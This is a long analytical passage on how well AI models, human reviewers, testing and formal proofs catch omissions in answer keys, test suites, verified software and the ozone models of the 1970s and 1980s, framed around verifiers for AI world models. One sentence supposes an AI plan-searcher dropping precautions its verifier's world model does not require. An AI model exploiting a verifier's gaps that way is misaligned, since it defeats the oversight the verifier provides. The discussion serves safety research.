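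Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters caught 71% of the wrong words and supplied 10% of the missing ones. The 14-billion version caught 86% and supplied 15%. Both were six to seven times better at catching wrong words than at supplying missing ones. The 72-billion version supplied 37.5% of the missing words, but largely by making more suggestions overall. It proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to keys that were already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models.

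The researchers then tried a stronger reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and corrected for false alarms. They used the dictionary keys and a second set of keys in which a mechanical rule, such as "ends in s", picked words from a 15-word list that the reviewer could see.

| Type of key | Error | Caught | Same kind of edit on a correct key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule | Wrong word included | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
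| Mechanical rule | Right word missing | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Dictionary | Wrong word included | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Dictionary | Right word missing | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

The 9-point difference could be due to chance. The −27 probably understates how well the reviewer catches omissions. To catch an omission, the reviewer had to name a word that the researchers had removed, whereas any addition to a correct key counted as a false alarm. A reviewer who adds words at random will rarely name the missing one, so subtracting the whole false-alarm rate is too harsh. This problem affects wrong inclusions less, because a key contains only a few words that the reviewer could remove.

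The naming argument also can't explain the result for the mechanical rules, because the reviewer was given every candidate and only had to apply the rule to each of 15 words. GPT-5.1 did worse than the naming argument implies it must, and a different procedure could presumably fix that.

Data from actual use show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues analysed a system that had used ten language models to write 43,227 scored school test items. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the models had to write a complete list of acceptable answers. Among 2,586 failures in open formats, a commercial evaluator attributed 316 to a missing answer and 33 to a wrong one. In the system's adversarial review stage, the number of wrong answers fell from one round to the next, while the number of missing answers rose.

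The researchers acknowledge that these figures are weak evidence. When the evaluator reviewed the same open-format items again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts. The direction is plausible, but the true ratio could be far from ten to one.

### Do the gaps matter?

Djaffal and colleagues didn't test whether the gaps in AI-written world models would change any decisions. Chen and colleagues tested the effects of gaps in answer keys by using the keys to train a small language model, rewarding it whenever its answer was on the key.

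In one task, the model had to give a whole number that satisfied a condition. The AI-written key contained 93% of the right answers, and a model trained on it answered correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for one trained on a complete key. On the dictionary task, the AI-written key contained only about half the right answers, and the model trained on it scored 18.5 points lower than the one trained on the complete key. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers scored both models against the dictionary that had supplied the complete key.

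Wrong entries in the keys also caused some of this loss. Nobody could have seen the loss from within training, because the model's score on the incomplete key kept improving. A verifier that approves plans using an incomplete world model creates a similar problem, because its record of approvals looks the same whether or not the world model is complete.

### When there is a rule to apply

Chen and colleagues also asked models to write the answer keys, and the results depended heavily on the type of task. They mostly used Qwen and other open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which had to answer in one attempt without reasoning. When asked about one word at a time, the Qwen models applied the mechanical rules fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.77 (1 is perfect). When asked to list all the words that fit, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48. But the three smaller ones scored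 0.98 or higher when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer ran it.

Reasoning helps in much the same way, because it lets a model work through the candidates one by one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1's score for listing was 0.26 below its score for judging, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.08 below. With reasoning on, the differences shrank to 0.01 and 0.04. So current models can produce complete lists when a short rule determines what belongs.

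This is fairly good news for the equations in a world model, because a physical law covers endless cases in one line, and an AI system that writes down the law doesn't have to remember the cases. It is less encouraging for the choice of variables, because no short rule generates everything that could affect the chlorine in a water supply.

### How complete is an AI-written specification?

A software test suite is a small formal specification. It runs a program on chosen inputs and accepts it only if the outputs match the expected ones. A suite that is too strict can reject correct programs, and one that omits a requirement can accept incorrect ones. Researchers can measure both faults by running the suite on programs they already know to be correct or incorrect.

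Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for 164 programming problems and ran them on 1,560 correct programs and 904 wrong ones. The Qwen suites rejected about 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The researchers examined one model's suites more closely and found that 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution, usually because the model had got the expected output wrong. Many suites also tested for requirements that were not in the task description.

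A test suite that rejects correct programs contains false requirements that someone wrote down. These are errors of commission, although Chen and colleagues describe the problem as another kind of omission, since correct programs are missing from what the suite accepts. The errors are easy to find because they are written down. Discarding every suite that rejected one known-correct program removed most of the suites, but it cut the rate of wrongful rejection from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less for nearly all of those that remained. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with those of a correct program saved many of the discarded suites and multiplied the number of usable suites by between three and eleven.

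The simple games in Djaffal and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. When a task is small and well described, AI systems seem more likely to add false requirements than to leave out real ones.

Reasoning helped less reliably here than on the mechanical rules. It cut the difference between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.1 didn't improve.

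The suites rejected at least 94% of wrong programs, but that rate measures their completeness only against 904 programs from two Qwen models. A suite could omit a requirement and score just as well if none of those programs violated it. The choice of correct programs also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues brought in correct programs from other model families, wrongful rejections by one model's surviving suites rose from 1% to 6.4%.

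Completeness scores for larger formal specifications have the same weakness if they are based on counting known bugs, and a proof can't make up for it.

### A world model has no transcript

Fox's remedy works because the transcript of a consultation contains nearly everything the note could reasonably include. The other tests also had the original poem, the dictionary, or a collection of programs to compare with. An auditor of a world model has no comparable list of everything in the world that matters.

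The nearest available evidence on reviewing without such a list is a 2025 study, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages didn't have the source document alongside, so they had to rely on their own sense of what a good message should contain. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors. So people with the right expertise aren't necessarily worse at catching omissions than other mistakes, although these physicians missed most of both. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative, because the task and documents differed from theirs.

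An AI auditor could assemble a substitute for the transcript by reading textbooks, accident reports and maintenance logs, listing every factor they mention, and checking whether the world model includes each one. Ammonia's effect on chlorine is standard water chemistry, so it would very likely be on the list. This method could improve on the fault-tree experiments, where people relied on what came to mind. A computer can also check thousands of factors overnight.

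The main practical difficulty would be false alarms. A good world model leaves out nearly everything, so almost every item on such a list would be missing from it, nearly always for good reason. In Fox and colleagues' study, for example, the cruder method listed about 62 facts per consultation without judging their importance, and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

Somebody therefore has to decide which omissions matter. On medical facts, two leading AI models agreed about severity barely more often than chance until researchers gave them written criteria, after which they agreed reasonably well. The decision is even harder for a world model, because an auditor needs measurements or a fuller model to find out how much chlorine the ammonia uses up, and how often.

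A list drawn from documents also leaves out any mechanism that nobody has written down. If the AI systems that write and audit the model were trained on the same documents, they will probably have the same gaps, so a second or third AI auditor would add less than it seems to.

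## Software: what reading, running and proving code each find

An AI auditor that works from documents can't find a mechanism nobody has written down, but someone who watches the system at work might. Software is a good place to compare the two approaches because people can read a program, run it, and count the faults each method finds. Reading a program resembles a model audit, and running it resembles a decision review. The match isn't exact because a world model, unlike a program, only describes something, but both are formal texts that can leave out a case that matters.

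### Errors that surface late

In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) studied errors that nobody had noticed until the software was in use. Glass, who worked at Boeing, took the 100 most recent error reports from each of two software systems for military aircraft. One system had about 500,000 instructions and, at its peak, 150 programmers. The other had about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers.

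The biggest category was omitted logic, where the program lacked code it should have had, with 60 of the 200 errors. For example, a program might change a variable's value and not restore it before using it elsewhere. Glass also counted 23 failures to reset data, 11 conditions that were too simple and 5 variables without a starting value. These are mostly omitted logic too, but Glass let an error count in more than one category, so the total number of omissions is between 60 and 99.

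This doesn't show that reviews are worse at catching omissions than other errors, because Glass didn't count the errors that reviews had already caught. If 30% of all programming errors are omissions, we'd expect 30% of the errors that survive review to be omissions too. In a set of faults that other researchers chose as typical of software, 10 of 34 (29%) were omissions. Omissions would stand out among the late errors only if the true figure for Glass's projects is well above 60.

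Glass thought careful people could catch most of these errors by reviewing the design and code in detail, working through the program by hand, and running tests based on a thorough specification. The difficulty was maintaining the necessary concentration on a program that size. Somebody had written "insufficient brain power applied during design" on one of the error reports.

### Readers and testers on the same programs

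The 34 typical faults come from an experiment that directly compared reading code with running it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, recruited 42 computer science students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. The participants looked for faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations, and a database of publications. At least 19 of the faults were real mistakes made during the programs' development.

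Each participant worked on three programs and used a different technique on each:

- In code reading, the participant had the specification and the code but couldn't run it. They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- In functional testing, the participant had the specification and could run the program but couldn't see the code. They chose inputs of every kind that the specification mentioned, including values at the limits.
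- In structural testing, the participant saw the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. They got the specification only afterwards, to check the results.

The first two columns of figures cover all 74 participants, and the last two cover the professionals.

| Technique | Omissions found | Errors of commission found | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
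|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 56% | 54% | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 61% | 54% | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 39% | 44% | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Readers found omissions about as often as they found false statements. They found about as many omissions as the functional testers did (56% compared with 61%, a difference that could be due to chance). The professionals found more faults overall, and found them faster, by reading than by either kind of testing. Among the students, reading was no better than functional testing.

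Structural testing was the technique that did badly on omissions, even though it involved running the program. In 44% of cases, the participants who used it found no omissions. Tests that run every statement in a program can't run one that is missing, so running a system reveals a gap only if somebody chooses a situation in which the gap matters. Functional testers got those situations from the specification.

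The readers had the specification too, which probably explains why they did so well. For instance, the text formatter's specification required it to reduce a run of spaces to one space, and the code never did. The plotting routine was supposed to accept negative numbers but left out every point with a negative y-value. A reader who has worked out what the code does can find both omissions by comparing that with the specification, much as Fox's AI judges did when they had a list of facts to check against a medical note.

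Basili and Selby deliberately excluded faults in the requirements and specifications. Their experiment therefore shows that inspectors can find omissions when they have an independent account of what should be there. Model auditors usually lack such an account, and the experiment didn't test how well inspectors do without one.

### Who knew what they had missed

Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of a program's faults they thought they had found. On average they estimated 75%, but the true figure was 50%. The code readers' estimates still followed their actual results closely, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.57 for structural testers, and there was none for functional testers.

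Basili, one of the two researchers, later wrote in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997) that readers correctly thought they had found about half the faults, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. After the study, more than 90% of the participants still believed that functional testing worked best.

This experiment is evidence against the idea that inspection makes people overconfident, because the people who overestimated what they had found were the ones who watched the program run. A plausible explanation is that readers notice which parts of the code they haven't understood, while testers see one correct result after another. Readers might not be as realistic about faults that no specification could reveal, because they would have no sign that their understanding was incomplete.

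NASA's software group then made reading part of its normal process, but this had very little effect on the number of defects. Basili suspected that programmers read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A further experiment supported his suspicion, as developers who couldn't test afterwards read more effectively than those who knew they could. Model auditors could also read less carefully if they know that a runtime monitor will check the system later.

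The group then tried a method called Cleanroom, in which developers aren't allowed to run their own code. In the first NASA project to use it, two developers read all the code, and failures during later testing fell by 25%. But both readers found the same fault only 26% of the time. Basili took this as a sign that they weren't applying the technique well.

That overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both readers missed. Suppose each finds a share p of all the faults, independently of the other. Among the faults that at least one of them finds, the share that both find is

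p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Suppose two readers each have the same probability p of finding any given fault, independently of each other, and 26% of the faults found were found by both. Then p/(2 − p) = 0.26, which gives p = 0.41, and the share of all faults that both miss is (1 − 0.41)², or about a third. This method estimates the share of faults overlooked without identifying them, but the estimate is probably too low. Readers with similar training tend to miss the same things, and a fault that neither could have thought of doesn't affect the overlap at all.

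### What the replications found

Later experiments didn't confirm that reading is better than testing. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues repeated the comparison eight times with a total of 455 students in Spain and Uruguay (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, 2012). They used three small programs with seven faults each. The two kinds of testing had average success rates of 79% and 78%. Reading, which they included in six of the experiments, had a success rate of 47%.

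The scoring favoured the testers, though. They got credit for a fault if one of their test cases would expose it, whether or not they noticed it, while readers had to report the fault. In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers noticed only 70% of the faults visible in their results. At the same rate here, the testers would have reported about 55% of the faults, and their lead over the readers would shrink from 32 percentage points to about 8.

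Olorisade, Vegas and Juristo's *Determining the effectiveness of three software evaluation techniques through informal aggregation* breaks down the results by type of fault. In four of the experiments with reading, readers reported on average 61% of missing error messages, 59% of missing starting values and 43% of missing conditions, an average of 54% for omissions. For errors of commission, the average was 43%, or 50% without spelling mistakes in messages, of which readers reported only 21%.

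Reading did worse than testing in these experiments, but it was no worse at finding omissions than at finding other faults. Juristo and colleagues found that faults of the same type were easy to find in one program and hard in another, and couldn't identify why. The participants were also students working on programs of a few hundred lines. Glass's late errors came from systems hundreds of times larger, in which one piece of code depends on many others.

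The replications support using more than one method. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), another replication, found that the techniques were consistently much more effective when combined.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Proof is a third way to check software, and the closest to guaranteed safe AI. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that share work or keep copies of the same data, so that the service continues if one fails. The computers coordinate by following a protocol, and protocols are hard to program correctly.

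The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, specifically for mistakes in the protocols, and found no protocol bugs. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four mature distributed systems without proofs. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented a type of mistake that experienced teams still make.

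But protocol bugs were only about 2% of that sample. Another 390 bugs, or 70%, were in data storage and management tools, which the three verified prototypes mostly didn't have. Even perfect proofs of the protocols would not have eliminated most of the known bugs in the mature systems.

The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the verified systems were all outside the verified code or in the proofs' assumptions. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. An inspector with little time should probably start where the verified code connects to the outside world.

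The tool bugs show that a verifier can fail even when its core logic is sound. IronFleet's build tool could report that any program was correct, even one with a false assertion. It read only the verifier's first message and missed the next, which reported that the program searching for proofs had crashed. The crash happened because IronFleet's developers had packaged that program with incompatible libraries. Running the tool on a program that should fail verification is enough to expose the problem.

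### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar stores data on several servers and is supposed to guarantee causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues showed how a single repeated packet could break this:

1. Client A sets an entry called "key" to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting a second entry, "key-effect", to "Reply".
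3. The network delivers another copy of the packet containing A's first change. The server applies it again, so "key" goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" in the second entry, looks up "key", and finds "NA" instead of the request.

Before applying a change, the server checks that it has already applied all the earlier changes that the new one depends on. An old change passes this check. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar sent its packets by UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver a packet twice, late or not at all.

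Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds as long as the network has the properties stated in their model. The bug is therefore more like the false sentence about the pump than the ammonia at the water plant. The model omitted repeated packets, but it included an assumption about the network that an inspector familiar with UDP would know was false. Writing down what a model assumes about its surroundings can turn an omission into a false statement, which is easier to find.

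It doesn't work for every omission. Verdi had three bugs that appeared when one server had fallen behind the others and needed to catch up. After about 200 missed requests, the backlog no longer fit in the space the receiving server had set aside, and that server crashed. After about 2,500, the sending server stopped answering its clients. Verdi's developers addressed both problems, and Fonseca and colleagues then found that after more than 500,000 missed requests, the sending server crashed because it ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to keep track of unfinished steps.

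The third crash happened in a function generated from verified code. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover how much stack memory the function would use. Stack memory was an omitted variable because it affected the outcome but wasn't in the model. Someone could have thought of it by reading the function, which calls itself once for each missing request. The researchers instead found it after fixes for the first two problems let the system run further.

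### A requirement missing from the specification

IronFleet had the reverse problem, with correct code but an incomplete specification. When a client sends a request and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. A server that carries out both copies might charge a customer twice. Programs like IronFleet usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring repeats. The guarantee that each request takes effect only once is called exactly-once semantics.

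IronFleet did ignore repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues showed this by changing seven lines of code to switch off the protection, and the altered program still passed verification.

Running the original program would not have exposed this gap, because the program behaved correctly. Reading the specification could expose it, but the researchers write that it wasn't obvious to them at first. IronFleet's developers said they had known about it. They thought that the property they had promised didn't include exactly-once semantics, and that the application using IronFleet could handle repeats itself. They responded by adding a comment to the code. Whether something counts as an omission can depend on what the reader expected, and a user who expected this guarantee would have trusted the proof too much.

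The researchers then built a tool that looks for such gaps automatically. It disables pieces of the code at random and runs the verifier each time. If the verifier still accepts the program, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification doesn't require something it should. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing requirement. A developer has to choose which functions to test, but needn't guess what the specification lacks.

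This partly counters the argument that a reviewer can test only what it can name, because the code already contains the answer. Something similar could work for a world model. Suppose operators at the water plant have always added extra chlorine after heavy rain, and nobody remembers why. An engineer could run the verifier on a plan without the extra dose. If the plan passes, either the habit is pointless or the model leaves out the reason for it. However, the method can't reveal a hazard that nobody has ever guarded against.

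Fonseca and colleagues also point out that verified code fails only if a mistake in the code coincides with a mistake in the specification or verifier that lets it through. IronFleet had a mistake of the second kind but no matching mistake in its code, so no user lost anything. An AI system that searches for the cheapest plan its verifier will accept could remove this protection, because the search will tend to drop any precaution that costs money and that the world model doesn't require.

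### Which method gets the credit

The researchers both inspected the software and ran it, so the study does not show that running software is better than inspecting it. They read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and guessed where a function might be missing or wrong. They also used fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. Their fuzzer repeated and reordered network packets, interrupted writes to the disk, and produced false error messages from the operating system.

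When they found a bug in one system, they also checked whether the other two had it, and they looked for bugs already known from systems without proofs. This gave them a list of possible omissions drawn from bugs in other systems.

The study doesn't record which method found each bug, so it can't show how many inspection alone would have found. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding them, so that result is a poor guide to how many unknown bugs it would catch. They also can't know how many bugs they missed. The study is therefore weak evidence about how best to find omissions, though it is good evidence that they tend to occur at the boundary of what a proof covers.

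### A hundred million runs of a verified program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent test, from April 2026, in which the fuzzing was more thorough. The program, lean-zip, compresses and decompresses files. Ten AI agents had written it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

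decompress(compress(data)) = data

In other words, compressing the data and then decompressing it always gives back exactly what went in.

That guarantee is strong but narrow. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, although lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format. The equation also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, so it doesn't cover how the program handles a malicious file from someone else.

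The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, wouldn't know the code had been verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against similar programs. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times with tools that detect improper memory use. They found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive because ordinary compression software has had such faults for decades.

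Those runs weren't independent random samples, because fuzzers keep adjusting inputs that look promising. If they had been, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 35 million causes a memory fault. Even a very low rate wouldn't rule out a file that works every time, and an attacker can look for such a file instead of choosing at random.

Two such files turned up, both only 156 bytes long. The first targeted the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the actual size of the file. The first file listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so the program ran out of memory and crashed. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

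The second file exposed a flaw in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The largest number it can handle is 2^64 − 1, and beyond that the count starts again from zero. If n is that largest number, n + 24 comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program try to read an enormous amount of data into them. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

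Neither flaw contradicts a theorem, because the archive code had no theorems and the proofs assumed that the runtime worked. An earlier study of compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, had a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues report that it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof. According to the lean-zip post, the CompCert bugs were in its unverified front end, not in the verified steps that optimise the code.

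Fuzzing doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular fault, which is its great advantage over reading. But it needs a visible sign of failure, such as a crash or a file that comes back altered, and IronFleet's missing requirement would have produced neither.

### Listing modules against theorems

An inspector could have found a gap in lean-zip's verification with much less work by listing the project's modules and the theorems that cover each one. The list would have shown no theorems for the archive module, which handles files from untrusted sources. The inspector wouldn't yet have known whether anything was wrong with that module, but would have known that it wasn't verified.

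The runtime isn't one of lean-zip's modules, so it would appear only on a longer list of everything the proofs assume. Even there, it might not have attracted much attention, because every Lean program relies on it.

The same exercise is possible for the 16 bugs in the distributed systems. The table sorts all 18 faults by whether such a list would have shown where to look.

| Where the fault was | Number of faults | Would the list show a gap? |
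|---|---|---|
| Shim-layer code in Verdi and Chapar | 9 | Yes, this code has no theorems |
| Archive module in lean-zip | 1 | Yes, this module has no theorems |
| Libraries, memory limits and runtimes that the code depends on | 3 | Only if the list includes them |
| Verification tools | 3 | Only if the list includes them |
| Specifications and checks that demand too little | 2 | No, because a theorem or check is already there |

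A list of modules would have pointed to 10 of the 18 faults, and a longer list of everything the proofs depend on would have pointed to another six. This count is generous, because someone would still have to find the fault in each module, and the longer list would include the whole operating system. Still, making the list takes far less time than eight months of searching.

It could also have had a larger benefit for lean-zip. Both harmful files worked by giving a false size, which the archive module passed on without checking. An inspector who noticed the blank next to that module and made it reject impossible sizes would have stopped both files, even without knowing about the runtime flaw. That flaw would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

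The list would miss two faults of a different kind. The theorem about IronFleet's server was true but didn't require enough, and a check in one of Chapar's example programs could never fail because it tested a condition that the program had already established. Finding either fault means reading what the theorem or check requires and asking whether that is enough.

An inspector at the water plant could make a similar list, with the equipment in one column and the model's equations and assumptions in the other. The space beside the thermometer would be blank, because the model treats its readings as exact and has no assumption about whether it works. The pipes would appear to be covered because the model subtracts 0.3 for them, but it ignores the extra chlorine lost when they are warm. As with IronFleet, the list has an entry, but the entry leaves out too much.

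A software project has a complete list of its own files, so a missing theorem leaves a visible blank. A list of the plant's equipment has no blank for the ammonia, because the ammonia comes from farmland. To get one, the inspector would have to extend the list to the river and the land that drains into it, and couldn't tell from the plant's records how far upstream to go.

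## The ozone hole: a decade of model reviews and a missing reaction

Few formal models have been inspected as much as those of the ozone layer. In the decade after 1975, governments and international bodies ran more than a dozen scientific assessments of the threat to ozone. Reviewers corrected important numbers, and the models were right that certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone. But the models did not show that about a third of the ozone over part of Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Unlike the ammonia at the water plant, the missing mechanism belonged to a class that scientists had discussed several times and judged too minor to include.

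### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies 20 to 30 km up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. They hardly react with anything, so they are safe to handle, but this also means that nothing near the ground removes them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere over decades and break apart there under ultraviolet light, which releases chlorine. Two NASA scientists described that same year what chlorine would do to ozone, as Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discerning Experts*, a history of scientific assessments:

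1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. A free oxygen atom takes it back, and the chlorine can start again.

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way, but much of the time it is bound in compounds that don't attack ozone. Chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they hold the chlorine until something releases it. For example, OH, a fragment of a water molecule, can break up hydrogen chloride. How much ozone disappears depends heavily on the share of chlorine held in reservoirs.

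The simplest models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. For every gas at every height, they calculated

change in the gas = amount that reactions make − amount that reactions destroy + net amount that mixing brings from above and below

The modeller supplied a list of reactions, a rate for each, and a value for atmospheric mixing. Omitting a reaction had the same effect as setting its rate to zero, just as omitting a cause from a fault tree has the same effect as setting its probability to zero.

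Free oxygen atoms are plentiful only high in the stratosphere, so the second step of the cycle is fastest there. The models therefore predicted a slow worldwide loss of ozone, mostly about 40 km up.

### Four reviews and their corrections

Molina and Rowland initially predicted an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over the next 100 years, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The US National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the science in 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1984.

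The Academy delayed its first review by several months because of chlorine nitrate. Early calculations gave this compound almost no role because it broke up as quickly as it formed in the laboratory, but the fast reaction took place on the walls of the apparatus. In early 1976 Rowland's group found that chlorine nitrate might last much longer in open air and store a lot of chlorine. With this correction, the Academy's best estimate was an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, within a range of 2% to 20%. If chlorine nitrate mattered less than the new data indicated, the loss could be up to 1.85 times as large, or about 13%.

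The 1979 review raised the estimate to 16.5%, with half of the loss expected in the next 30 years (Jacobs 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The main reason was a new measurement showing that HO₂ reacts with nitric oxide much faster than modellers had assumed. The reaction produces OH, and more OH means less chlorine stays in hydrogen chloride. Later measurements of other reactions brought the calculated amount of OH back down, and the 1982 review lowered the estimate to 5–9%. The 1984 review lowered it again, to 2–4%. Reason reported that by then the Academy thought total ozone might even increase, because other gases were also building up.

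These corrections show how inspection can help fix errors in what a model includes. Chemists could see from the list of reactions what to measure, and could replace a wrong number with a better measurement without rethinking the model. From the late 1970s, the chemist Robert Watson and others published agreed rates for the important reactions, with an uncertainty for each, so that modellers could tell whether a disagreement came from the rates or from something else. Every later estimate of the ozone loss from CFCs fell within the 1976 range of 2% to 20%.

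That range covered the uncertainty in the numbers the model contained. The Academy's panel knew that something might be missing, but it expected two more years of research to make it much less likely that anyone would later find an "unidentified factor that has a major effect" on the predictions. Research over those two years improved the rates but didn't identify the factor.

A British government assessment in 1979 was more sceptical. Its scientists found general agreement on an ozone loss of 5% to 20%, but pointed out that independent groups who share the same assumptions can agree and still be wrong. In the policy section, officials took the gaps in understanding as a reason not to regulate strictly yet. They were right to doubt the model, but an incomplete model can also underestimate a danger.

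### A third of the ozone missing in spring

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. The spring ozone layer there began thinning in the late 1970s. By 1984 it was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Scientists at the time generally expected a global loss of about 5%, and only after many decades.

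Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) compared the measurements with the models' predictions in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Recent assessments had relied on single-column models for a latitude of 30 degrees north, and readers often assumed the results applied globally. These models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least a decade.

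The projected global average could still have been about right. The area south of 60°S is 6.7% of the Earth's surface. If the ozone layer were equally thick everywhere, losing a third of the ozone there for two months of the year would lower the global annual average by only 0.333 × 0.067 × 2/12, or about 0.4%. A world with an ozone hole would therefore have met a safety specification that set a limit only on the global average.

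An appendix to the National Academies' 1982 review had already warned that research concentrated too much on total ozone and too little on how its distribution might change with height and latitude. An inspector who didn't know the missing reaction could not have done much more. The warning identified the right kind of gap, but it gave nobody a particular reason to look at Antarctica in spring.

Farman and colleagues suspected chlorine. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to it by changing the balance between two nitrogen oxides. That wasn't the main mechanism, but their measurements didn't depend on the explanation and revealed the ozone loss before anyone had identified its cause.

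The next big international assessment was almost finished when news of the discovery arrived. The assessment came out in 1986 with a short paragraph that noted the discovery "with great interest" and recommended close attention to it in the near future.

### Did the satellite throw the readings away?

According to a popular story, a NASA satellite had detected the hole for years, but its software discarded the low readings. The historian Keynyn Brysse repeats the story in *Neil Harris* (2009), an interview with the ozone researcher, and Harris agrees with it. In this version, the software ignored readings below 120 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead, where about 300 is typical.

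That cut-off is too low to explain much. In October 1982 the Syowa station in Antarctica measured about 200, which a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) timeline lists as unusually low. Software that rejected values below 120 would have kept a reading like that. NASA scientists later used the satellite's own record to show that the October minimum fell by 40% between 1979 and 1985, so the data had not been lost.

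By the NASA team's own account, the software marked readings below 180 as suspect but stored them. When the team examined the marked readings in 1984, it had some reason to distrust its satellite, because a ground station at the South Pole had mistakenly reported normal values. The story is wrong that the readings were deleted, but right that the software treated the most important ones as probable errors. A runtime monitor, which compares observations with a model's predictions during use, could fail in the same way if its designers decide in advance which observations are believable.

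The Syowa measurement did not pass through such a filter. Scientists reported it at a symposium, but nobody recognised its significance until the following year.

Harris's work shows a less famous way to overlook a change. Earlier analysts of the northern records had averaged over the whole year and all latitudes, and had given more weight to the summer months because they vary less. The ozone losses were greatest in winter and at high latitudes, so each of these choices helped to hide them. Harris, then a doctoral student of Rowland's, took the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which goes back to 1926, and found the seasonal pattern by comparing each month's average before and after 1970. Harris thought earlier analysts could probably have found it too by looking season by season.

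### How cloud particles release chlorine

The missing mechanism works like this:

1. In the Antarctic winter, winds circle the pole and isolate the air inside. It gets no sunlight and cools to below −77°C, at which point thin clouds of water and acids form in the stratosphere.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate meet on the surface of the cloud particles and react: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas escapes, while the nitric acid stays in the ice.
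3. In spring the sun returns and splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which attack ozone.
4. Nitrogen dioxide would normally put this chlorine back into storage as chlorine nitrate. But much of the nitrogen is now in the ice as nitric acid, so the chlorine stays active.
5. There are too few free oxygen atoms at this height to complete the original cycle quickly. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms.

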